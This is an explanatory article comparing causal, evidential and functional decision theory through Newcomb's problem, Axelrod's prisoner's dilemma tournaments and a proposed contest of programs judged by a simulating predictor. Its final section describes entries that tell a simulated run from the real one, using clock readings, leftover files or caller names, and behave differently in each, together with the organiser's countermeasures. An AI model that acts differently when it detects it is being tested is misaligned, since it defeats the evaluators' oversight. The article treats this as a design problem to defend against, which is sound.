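# Testing decision theories in a tournament of programs that face a simulating predictor

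## Newcomb's problem, three decision theories and Axelrod's tournaments

A decision theory is a rule for determining which of the available actions is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. The main decision theories agree about most choices but disagree about what to do when someone has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the best known of them, Newcomb's problem.

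One proposal for comparing the theories follows the format of two tournaments of computer programs that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran around 1980. Entrants would write each theory as a program, and a predictor would run or analyse the program before giving it a payoff of the kind used in Newcomb's problem. The organisers would then compare the scores.

### Newcomb's problem

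An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents now.

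| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing is based on the predictor's record. If you take one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it and the million is there, whereas if you take both, it very probably foresaw that too and you leave with $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the box is already full or already empty, and in either case, as each column of the table shows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the state of the world.

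Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxers then average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers find the million only when the predictor has made a mistake, and they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. For a predictor of accuracy r the averages are

One-boxing: r × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxers do better when 2,000,000 × r exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when r exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At exactly 0.5005, both groups average $500,500.

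The predictor might also predict one kind of agent more accurately than the other. If it is right about one-boxers with probability r₁ and about two-boxers with probability r₂, one-boxers earn more on average when r₁ + r₂ exceeds 1.001. This requires the predictor to tell the two kinds of agent apart. For example, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so the sum is exactly 1. Every opaque box is then full, and two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead.

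Defenders of two-boxing accept this arithmetic but deny that it settles what an agent should do once the boxes are in place. A recent example is the statistician Radford Neal, whose *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the two arguments really conflict. The predictor must be part of the physical world and unable to see the future. The agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking could influence the prediction through ordinary causes. She must care only about the money from this one round, and must know nothing about herself that suggests the predictor is more or less accurate than usual in her case.

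Neal argues that a predictor who relies on statistical patterns, such as age or school grades, could meet these conditions today, and that the agent should take both boxes against such a predictor. He thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and Neal concludes that she should take one box, on causal as well as evidential grounds. On his view, the right choice depends on how the predictor works as well as how often it is right.

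### Three decision theories

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all direct the agent to maximise expected utility: to weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent has observed, U(o) is the value of an outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would occur in a hypothetical situation where the agent does a. All three theories use this sum but construct the hypothetical differently. Topper (2020) explains the difference in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. An agent adds the action she is considering to her present picture of the world, then adjusts the rest to fit. The evidential theory makes large adjustments,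 the causal theory makes very small ones, and the functional theory is somewhere in between.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the rule to choose the action on whose performance the expected outcome is best, counting the action as evidence. In symbols, choose the a that maximises

E(V | x, a)

where V is the value of the outcome, E stands for its expected value, and the bar means "given that". Given one-boxing, the chance of a full box is 99%, so one-boxing scores $990,000 against $11,000, and an EDT agent takes one box. There is a wrinkle. An agent who is already certain of her own choice cannot condition on the alternative, because the alternative has probability zero and the formula passes over it. An EDT agent who begins by being sure that she will two-box therefore does two-box.

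**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares use the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the agent maximises

E(V | do(a), x)

The do operator works on a graph of causes and effects. It sets the action to a, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is upstream of the action, so the agent gives a full box the same probability p in both hypotheticals. One-boxing scores p × 1,000,000, and two-boxing scores p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing scores higher for every p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes, and a competent predictor will have foreseen this.

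**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside a predictor. The agent maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what. The graph covers logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. The formula has the same do operator as CDT but applies it in a different place. A CDT agent varies her physical act, while an FDT agent varies the result of the computation that produces the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it would make no sense to imagine one of them giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. In the FDT agent's hypotheticals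 the forecast therefore moves with her choice. She arrives at the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the EDT agent, and takes one box.

A second problem, the smoking lesion, separates FDT from EDT. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them lung cancer 99% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The CDT agent smokes because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. The FDT agent also smokes because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she has no grounds to imagine it changing with her decision. Some philosophers have amended EDT so that its followers smoke, but the amended versions also have them two-box in Newcomb's problem.

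FDT requires an agent to work out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. If the procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would follow if it output "two boxes" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for answering such questions. Their formula takes the graph G as given, and they describe working out that graph from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. A person can draw the graph by hand for Newcomb's problem, but a program that follows FDT in unfamiliar problems would need another way to get it.

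Two relatives of FDT also appear in proposals of this kind. Timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky presented in 2010, also has the agent choose as if she were settling the output of an abstract computation. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, has the agent choose a policy in advance, that is, a plan assigning an action to every input she might receive. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate FDT over policies, although they say this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

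### The prisoner's dilemma and the duplicate opponent

The game in Axelrod's tournaments, the prisoner's dilemma, is older than Newcomb's problem. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gave each player 3 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Defecting therefore earns more points against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and against a defector (1 instead of 0). Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

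Now suppose that your opponent is a duplicate who reasons exactly as you do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The table for Newcomb's problem has the same four sums in the same places. Cooperating corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind, and the duplicate's choice corresponds to the forecast. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her duplicate's. Her duplicate does the same, so each gets $1,000. EDT and FDT agents cooperate with their duplicates and get $1,000,000 each.

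Neal doubts the parallel. He thinks that the prisoner's dilemma has more in common with a simpler variant of Newcomb's problem, which he constructed to bring out ordinary causal intuitions, and he concludes that the players should defect. His doubt is most persuasive for human opponents, who are never exact copies of one another, whereas the organiser of a program tournament can easily create an exact copy by running the same code twice.

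In Axelrod's first tournament, every entry played a game against its own twin, but it had no way to recognise the twin because it received only the history of moves so far. Axelrod's assumptions also expressly ruled out any way for a player to be sure of the other's next move. That excluded rules such as "make the choice that the other player is about to make". Such rules become possible in a contest where the programs or a predictor can read an opponent's source code.

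### Axelrod's two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament. Axelrod wanted advice on how to play the game repeatedly against the same opponent, and he thought that existing research offered little. He therefore invited specialists, mostly people who had published on game theory, to submit programs. He received fourteen entries from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology, and added RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability. Every program played every other program and its own twin in games of exactly 200 moves. Axelrod ran the whole round robin five times, for a total of 120,000 moves. A program's score was its average number of points per game. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

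The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won with an average score of 504. Submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, it cooperates on the first move and then repeats its opponent's previous move. The eight highest entries, with averages between 472 and 504, were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect (he ignored defections in the last couple of moves). The best of the other entries averaged 401.

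Nice programs scored close to 600 against one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the other programs. Axelrod found that just two of those others largely determined the order at the top. He called them kingmakers because they had this effect despite doing badly themselves. If those two had not been entered, another nice program might well have come first.

Axelrod described the second tournament later the same year in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). He circulated the results of the first and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists, with some from professors of biology, physics and computer science as well as the earlier disciplines. Adding RANDOM brought the field to 63, the figure given in some later work; *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion,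 2003) has the breakdown. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. In a game of known length, a player can defect on the last move without retaliation, and once both players expect that, the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, which gives a median of 200 moves. He then drew five lengths at random, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again, and it won again.

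Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It avoids needless conflict by cooperating as long as the other player does, retaliates at once against a defection, returns to cooperation afterwards, and behaves clearly enough for an opponent to adapt to it. He claimed that reciprocity does well across a wide variety of opponents, though he explains earlier in the same book that no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. His evidence for reciprocity was two collections of programs that volunteers had happened to send.

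### Reruns and larger fields

Researchers have since tested how much the victories depended on those collections. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first systematic reproduction. The code of the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code of the entries to the second survives. Knight and colleagues changed it as little as they could to run it on modern machines. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random moves and Axelrod had played each pairing only five times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won about 31%. Borufsen's program mostly behaves like Tit for Tat, but it can escape runs of mutual retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent looks random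 or hostile. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner, but with different random numbers Borufsen's little-known program could easily have won.

The reruns also revealed a programming error in Danny Champion's entry, which came second in 1980. The program counts its opponent's cooperative moves, but the surviving code never sets the count to zero at the start of a match, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. After Knight and colleagues corrected this, the entry finished twelfth, but they do not know whether the error affected the original ranking. Comparing decision theories through programs carries the same risk, because a tournament scores the code, including its mistakes, and tests the idea behind it only indirectly.

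Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if more people had accepted Axelrod's invitation. They drew on 209 other strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library. When they added one newcomer to the original 1980 field, Tit for Tat still won in 177 of the 209 possible cases, or 85%. It won in 72% of cases with two newcomers, 61% with three and 75% with four. Borufsen's program won most of the rest. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 63% above, because they are based on different choices of newcomer and the 63% is based on different random numbers.

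On average, the programs in that field cooperated on 75% of their moves. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the entrants having read the first results, as many had designed programs to resemble Tit for Tat or to cooperate with it. Tit for Tat's second victory is therefore weaker independent confirmation than it appears, because its first victory had influenced the programs it faced.

In a tournament of all 272 available strategies, the best of the 1980 entries was Borufsen's, which came sixteenth. A learning algorithm had tuned most of the strategies above it. An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), ran 176 strategies against one another 50,000 times. Trained strategies also took the top eleven places by median score there, and Tit for Tat never came first. But the researchers had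 trained these strategies to score well against opponents drawn largely from the same library, so the ranking partly measures how well a strategy fits a field that its makers, unlike the 1980 entrants, had already seen.

Small errors also matter. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the 1980 field a 1% chance of flipping between cooperation and defection, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Tit for Tat dropped behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Tit for Tat cannot recognise an accident, so a single slip between two copies starts a long exchange of retaliation. Knight and colleagues add, fairly, that the 1980 entrants would probably have built in more forgiveness if the rules had mentioned noise. In the full library tournament with 5% noise, one of the old entries came third.

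The advice people draw from these tournaments has changed with the field of competitors. Axelrod told players not to envy the other player's success and not to be too clever. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, as summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, covers a later study of 195 strategies, in which the winners were still nice and still reciprocated, but were also clever, slightly envious and quick to adapt to their surroundings.

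Which program wins a tournament depends on whether the organiser ranks entries by total points or by matches won. Tit for Tat never defects first, so it can at best tie with its opponent in a match. In the tournament that Harper and colleagues ran, a program that always defects beat about 162 of its 175 opponents head to head. It and one other program won the most matches, but neither reached the top fifteen on points.

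## The proposed contest and its rules

In Axelrod's tournaments, an entry could learn about its opponent only by playing against it. The contest proposed for decision theories depends on the fact that a program can also be read as text, so an organiser can give each entry its opponent's full code before either moves. Much of this arrangement comes from work on the prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s and early 1990s.

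### Programs that read each other's code

R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario described programs of this kind in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result independently and heard of McAfee's article only when his own was about to be printed. Both proposed a program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

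Howard started from an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. On this view, each player can expect the other to do whatever she does, and so should cooperate. Howard found the argument strange and wanted to avoid the questions it raises about free will and backward causation. He replaced the people with programs so that he would not have to assume anything about rationality.

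In Howard's imaginary tournament, each player meets every other player exactly once. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. The organiser enters several copies of each program. Players cannot recognise one another as individuals, but each receives its opponent's program as data. Howard took the idea of sharing programs from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads.

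An obvious entry would simulate its opponent and choose the best reply. Two such entries would simulate each other forever, so Howard added a limit on computing time or on the number of program steps. He also pointed out that the simulation seems unnecessary, since defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does.

The program that compares codes, which Howard called MIRROR, nevertheless does better than a program that always defects. In a field of five copies of each, every player has nine opponents. A defector gets 1 point from each opponent, for a total of 9. A MIRROR player gets 2 points from each of the four other MIRROR players and 1 point from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

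MIRROR has to recognise its own code, but it cannot store a complete copy for comparison, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard used a standard trick from mathematical logic. MIRROR consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the first part of the opponent's code matches the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks, so the two checks cover the whole program. Howard published a working version in BASIC.

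If someone copies MIRROR and inserts an extra space, the two versions defect against each other. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, which would let otherwise different programs cooperate. He still considered it a problem to make a program cooperate with a wider range of opponents without leaving it open to exploitation.

Howard also put a predictor into his tournament. If some programs run on a computer fast enough that they can always work out what the slower programs will do against them, a fast program can play whatever move it forecasts from its opponent, a strategy he called TAT-FOR-TAT. A slow program that cooperates with it gets 2 points, and one that defects gets 1. Defecting still dominates cooperating, but Howard observed that the slow program is in effect facing Newcomb's problem, and he concluded that it should cooperate. He added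 that no program could forecast all the others. For any program that always stops, some other program can run long enough to forecast it.

### Danielson's moral robots

The philosopher Peter Danielson built tournaments of this kind to find out whether it can be rational to be moral. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, constructed "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a related game where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that Danielson avoided repeated games because he thought players who cooperate for the sake of future rounds are only being selfish in the long term. He wanted single encounters, so he wrote PROLOG programs that could recognise each other's strategies and predict each other's moves.

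The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a "conditional cooperator", which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. Danielson saw no reason to cooperate with players who cooperate with everybody. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with players who make their own cooperation depend on receiving it. With Howard's payoffs, which Philipps also uses, the conditional cooperator gets 2 points from an unconditional cooperator, and the reciprocal cooperator gets 3.

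Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson replied with an evolutionary test, influenced by Axelrod's work, in which successful strategies spread. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, which sustains the defectors who exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the defectors. Philipps objected that the same reasoning, applied to real people, would recommend getting rid of the careless to starve the profiteers. He questioned what the scores establish without disputing the scores themselves, much as defenders of two-boxing accept that one-boxers become richer.

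### The game of submitting a program

Later work generalized these games. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), which traces this research back to McAfee and Howard, calls the general form the "program meta game". Two people each submit a program to play some underlying game for them, and each program receives the other as input before choosing a move.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player would gain by changing hers alone. It is an equilibrium for both people to submit MIRROR, because if one of them changed her program in any way, the other's MIRROR would defect and she would get at most 1 point instead of 2. Submitting two programs that always defect is also an equilibrium. Access to code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and in some games it adds equilibria that are worse for everyone than those of the underlying game.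 The result of such a contest also depends on which programs people send, so nobody can calculate it from the rules alone.

### A budget for running the opponent

In 2011, a group of amateurs held a conventional repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament and afterwards discussed variants online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Soares, suggested giving each entry a copy of its opponent's source code and a budget of 10,000 instructions per turn to analyse it. If either entry used up its budget, the round would be void and both would score zero.

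Yudkowsky also proposed a standard function for running the opponent's code for a chosen number of instructions. If that code tried to run its own simulation, the entry could either let it run or supply a result. This let an entry find out how its opponent would act on learning that the entry was going to cooperate. It also avoids the endless regress in Howard's tournament, because each entry can decide where the nested simulations stop. Another participant, writing as Darius, soon produced a working program of this kind.

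The time limit affects strategy as well as keeping the contest finite. One participant said that he would write an entry whose code took exactly 10,000 instructions to run, so that no opponent could finish simulating it. Another replied that his own entry would defect whenever it could not finish its calculation. Someone else proposed that running out of time should count as defection, because void rounds added an unnecessary outcome to the game.

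### The imagined tournament of 2012

*Decision Theories*, a 2012 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, used an imagined tournament to explain and compare causal, timeless, updateless and other decision theories. The author chose what he called a completely artificial setting because real decisions involve complications that have little to do with decision theory, such as people's uncertainty about whether their perceptions and memories are accurate. Giving a program the exact rules of a game removes this uncertainty, and writing the program requires spelling out how it reaches a decision.

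Entrants do not know which games their programs will play. They know only these ground rules:

- In each game, an entry faces one opponent, and the two choose separately from several options. Each has its own source of randomness, so it may choose at random.
- The expected payoffs depend only on what the two programs choose, so a table can represent any of the games.
- Each program can read the source code of its opponent and of the game.
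- Programs carry no memory from one round to the next and cannot modify their own code.
- Many opponents come from other people trying to win prizes. The organisers also include special programs to test how entries react, such as one that always cooperates or a version of Newcomb's predictor.
- The field may contain exact copies of an entry. The program cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, and its entrant receives only what the original wins.
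- There are plenty of prizes, so entrants have no need to make anyone else lose.
- There are enough games for most of the luck to even out. Entrants should therefore aim for the highest expected payoff per round.

Because the games are unknown, an entrant cannot just write "take one box" or "cooperate with copies" into the code. She has to supply a method that produces a choice in any game, which is what a decision theory is supposed to be. The author ruled out memory to simplify the analysis and because cooperation would be more impressive among programs that nobody can exploit.

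Newcomb's predictor enters this tournament as an ordinary player with its own payoffs. The author gives it a reward when its move matches the entry's choice exactly. With a reward of 1 for a match, the game looks like this:

| | Predictor fills the opaque box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry one-boxes | Entry $1,000,000, predictor 1 | Entry $0, predictor 0 |
| Entry two-boxes | Entry $1,001,000, predictor 0 | Entry $1,000, predictor 1 |

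This game has only one Nash equilibrium, because two-boxing dominates for the entry and the predictor's best reply to two-boxing is an empty box. The author describes playing a Nash equilibrium as a decent fallback for a program that cannot work out what its opponent will do, since it protects the program from exploitation. Here the fallback earns $1,000. To win the million, an entry must take into account that the predictor has read its code, a fact the table omits.

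The entry has also read the predictor's code, whereas the agent in the original problem knows only that the predictor is reliable. The author acknowledges that if each tries to deduce the other's choice first, both may fail. Howard avoided this by giving the predictor a faster computer. The 2012 rules set no limit on computing time and no penalty for a program that never answers. Anyone who wanted to hold the tournament would have to add both, though their absence does little harm in a thought experiment.

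The program meta game is well defined. Its players are the entrants, and their moves are the programs they submit. A commenter on *Decision Theories* objected that the game was ill-posed, arguing that programs that can read each other are playing a "Prisoners' Meta-Dilemma" rather than the prisoner's dilemma, and that a player's method of deciding ought to stay outside the game. He was right that the game is different, but that does not make it ill-posed. An entrant submits her code before the predictor reads it, so her choice of program causally affects the prediction. Even a committed defender of CDT therefore has a reason to submit a program that takes one box.

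### What changes from Axelrod's rules

The table compares Axelrod's tournaments with the two imagined ones.

| | Axelrod | Howard | *Decision Theories* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Various, unknown to entrants |
| Play between two programs | Repeated, in long matches | Once | Separate rounds, with no memory |
| Information about the opponent | Its past moves | Its program | Its source code |
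| Copies of an entry | One twin | Several | Possibly some |
| Predictor | None | A program on a faster computer | A special player |

The most important change from Axelrod's tournaments is that the game is one-shot rather than repeated. Cooperation made sense in those tournaments because an opponent could retaliate on the next move. In a one-shot contest, Tit for Tat could not punish a defection because there would be no second move.

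A program that can inspect its opponent's source code also doesn't need to rely on reputation. Howard mentions an entry in Axelrod's tournament, by J. Graaskamp, that tried to recognise its twin from how the other program played the first 56 moves. A program that reads source code can identify its twin before the first move, and can respond to what an opponent would do as well as what it has done.

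On the other hand, inspection can give too much weight to trivial differences in code. Two versions of MIRROR can fail to cooperate because one has an extra space, whereas two versions of Tit for Tat cooperate even if they are written in different languages. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* examines a less brittle arrangement, in which each program receives only a number that measures how much its opponent differs from it. Each program cooperates if its number is no higher than a threshold of its own. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

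If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the gap is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose each program gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. If an entrant lowers her program's threshold from 1 to 0.9, she creates a gap of 0.1. Her program then defects 20% of the time and its opponent 10%, and her average falls from 3 points to 2.9. A small difference between thresholds therefore reduces cooperation slightly instead of ending it.

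### The general form of the contest

All of these contests can use the same scoring formula. If p is an entry, its score is

S(p) = Σ w(e) × E[u(e, p)]

The sum runs over the problems e in the contest. u(e, p) is the payoff that entry p gets in problem e, E is the average over anything random, such as a predictor's mistakes or a program's own coin flips, and w(e) is the weight the organiser gives to the problem. The entry with the highest S(p) wins. The scores rank the programs, and through them the theories they represent. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* instead ranks the options within a single decision by having them compete in pairs.

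The organiser must choose the predictor, the form of the entries, the problems, their weights and the field before the formula can give a result. She must decide how the predictor makes its forecasts and how accurate they are. She must also decide what the entries can read and how long they can run. The problems might be limited to the prisoner's dilemma, as in Howard's tournament, or include many games that the entrants have not seen.

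Weights are necessary partly because the problems may have payoffs on different scales. Against a perfect predictor, one-boxing beats two-boxing by $999,000, while a single move in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma is worth at most 5 points. If the organiser added the two sets of payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma would hardly affect the ranking.

The mix of entries affects the scores because a meeting with another entry is also a problem, and its weight depends on how many copies of that entry are present. In Howard's example, a MIRROR player faces four other copies of MIRROR and five defectors. Its average score is 4/9 × 2 + 5/9 × 1, or about 1.44, against 1 for a defector. If there are m copies of MIRROR and all other entries are defectors, each copy finishes m − 1 points ahead of each defector in total, so a single copy only ties with them.

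If the organiser adds some TAT-FOR-TAT players to the field, MIRROR does not recognise them as copies and defects, so it gets 1 point from each, the same as a defector. A program that cooperates with forecasters as well as with its own copies gets 2 points from each TAT-FOR-TAT player. Howard accepted that there may be no program that is best against every population of opponents.

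## How the predictor predicts a program

Philosophers usually describe Newcomb's problem without explaining how the predictor works. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that scenarios with such gaps may be incoherent, and they recommend studying computer programs instead, where every detail can be specified. The organiser of a tournament must write the predictor as code, and small decisions in that code can change which entry wins.

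### A simulating predictor

The most direct method is to run the entry in advance and see what it does. A simulating predictor runs the entry's code on the same input that the entry will later receive, and treats the output as its forecast. One round of Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

```
play_newcomb(entry):
    forecast = run(entry, rules)      # simulated run
    if forecast is "one box":
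        opaque = 1,000,000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = run(entry, rules)        # real run
    if choice is "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1,000
```

The input, "rules", describes the problem. If the program uses no randomness and both runs are alike, it gives the same answer twice, so the forecast is always right.

Predicting a person this way would be far harder than predicting a program, which an organiser can copy exactly along with its input. Neal argues that the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the brain, because a choice might depend on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Quantum physics also rules out a perfect copy of a person, since nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it.

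The table gives the results for four simple entries.

| Entry | Simulated run | Opaque box | Real run | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | One box | Full | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | Both boxes | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| One-boxes with probability q | One box with probability q | Full with probability q | One box with probability q | q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 |
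| Detects the simulation | One box | Full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

An entry can get $0 or $1,001,000 only if its two runs produce different outputs. This can happen if the entry uses randomness or has some clue about which run it is in.

### Entries that choose at random

The table's result for the randomising entry is for a predictor that samples one run, independent of the real run. The box is full with probability q, and the real run collects the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − q. Raising q by one percentage point therefore adds $10,000 to the average payoff and subtracts $10. An entrant facing this predictor should set q to 1, which means not randomising.

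The forecast matches the choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². For an entry that flips a fair coin this is one half, so even a flawless simulation predicts it no better than a guess. If the entry uses a pseudo-random generator, which computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed, the organiser can fix this by giving both runs the same seed. Both runs then make the same choice, and the forecast is always right. The average payoff stays the same, because the box is still full with probability q and the entry still takes both boxes with probability 1 − q, but the outcomes of $0 and $1,001,000 no longer occur. Neal gives the similar example of a person who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result is effectively random for her until she does the sum, but a predictor that simulated her thoughts would do the same sum.

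A different rule for filling the box gives different advice. Say the predictor fills it whenever q exceeds one half. An entry above that threshold always finds the million, and its average is

1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

When q is just above one half, this comes to about $1,000,500. The entry beats the committed one-boxer because it takes the extra $1,000 nearly half the time without penalty under the rule.

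To apply this rule exactly, the predictor has to know q, perhaps by reading it in the code. If it has to estimate q from repeated runs, an entry with q too close to the threshold risks being wrongly predicted to two-box. If the predictor runs the entry 1,001 times and goes by the majority, an entry with q = 0.51 will fail to get a one-boxing majority about a quarter of the time, so it averages roughly $740,000. An entry with q = 0.6 almost never fails and averages $1,000,400. If the predictor makes only three runs, the best entry two-boxes once in every 6,000 rounds and averages about 8 cents more per round than the committed one-boxer.

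Neal found something similar for simulated people. When the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them to improve its forecast, a participant may do best to choose at random. For example, if the predictor takes a majority vote of 1,001 runs, and each run reports the wrong choice 10% of the time, a committed one-boxer appears to one-box in about 90% of the runs and an entry with q = 0.7 in about 66%. Both get a full box almost every time, and the randomiser averages $300 more. The predictor has to tolerate some contrary results because its own simulations produce them, and this tolerance lets an entry sometimes take both boxes and still be predicted to one-box.

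Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that anyone who randomises finds the opaque box empty. An entry that randomised would then average at most $1,000. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed filling the box with the same probability that the participant has chosen for taking one box, which gives the same average as the single sampled run. EDT then recommends one-boxing with certainty and CDT recommends two-boxing with certainty, so the two theories still disagree. Neal notes, however, that the predictor may be right only half the time.

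Randomising also gives the agent information about the box. In one of Neal's examples, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and predicts the more likely choice for each is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full, and she might then be tempted to take both boxes instead of randomising. A program would gain nothing by reasoning like this, because the simulated run would reason the same way and also take both boxes.

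### Entries that tell the two runs apart

The entry in the last row of the table scores highest without using any theory of rational choice. It only has to distinguish the simulation from the real run. It might read the computer's clock, leave a file behind during the simulation and look for it later, or check whether the function that called it is named "predictor". Any of these differences violates the definition of a simulating predictor, which requires the input to be the same both times, but a careless organiser could allow one without noticing.

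She can remove most of the clues by running the entry in a fresh, sealed environment each time, with no clock, no network and no files from earlier runs. Neal similarly requires that human participants' examination and deliberation rooms be isolated from the outside world. It is hard to be sure that nothing has leaked through. Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulations are good enough to be indistinguishable from reality, and acknowledge that this assumption can be problematic.

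A second safeguard works even if a clue gets through. The organiser runs the entry twice, records both answers, and only then flips a coin to decide which answer is the forecast and which is the choice. An entry that detects it is in the second run gains nothing, because the coin has not yet been flipped. If it one-boxes in one run and two-boxes in the other, it gets $1,001,000 when the one-boxing answer becomes the forecast and $0 when that answer becomes the choice. Its average is $500,500, about half what it would have earned by one-boxing both times.

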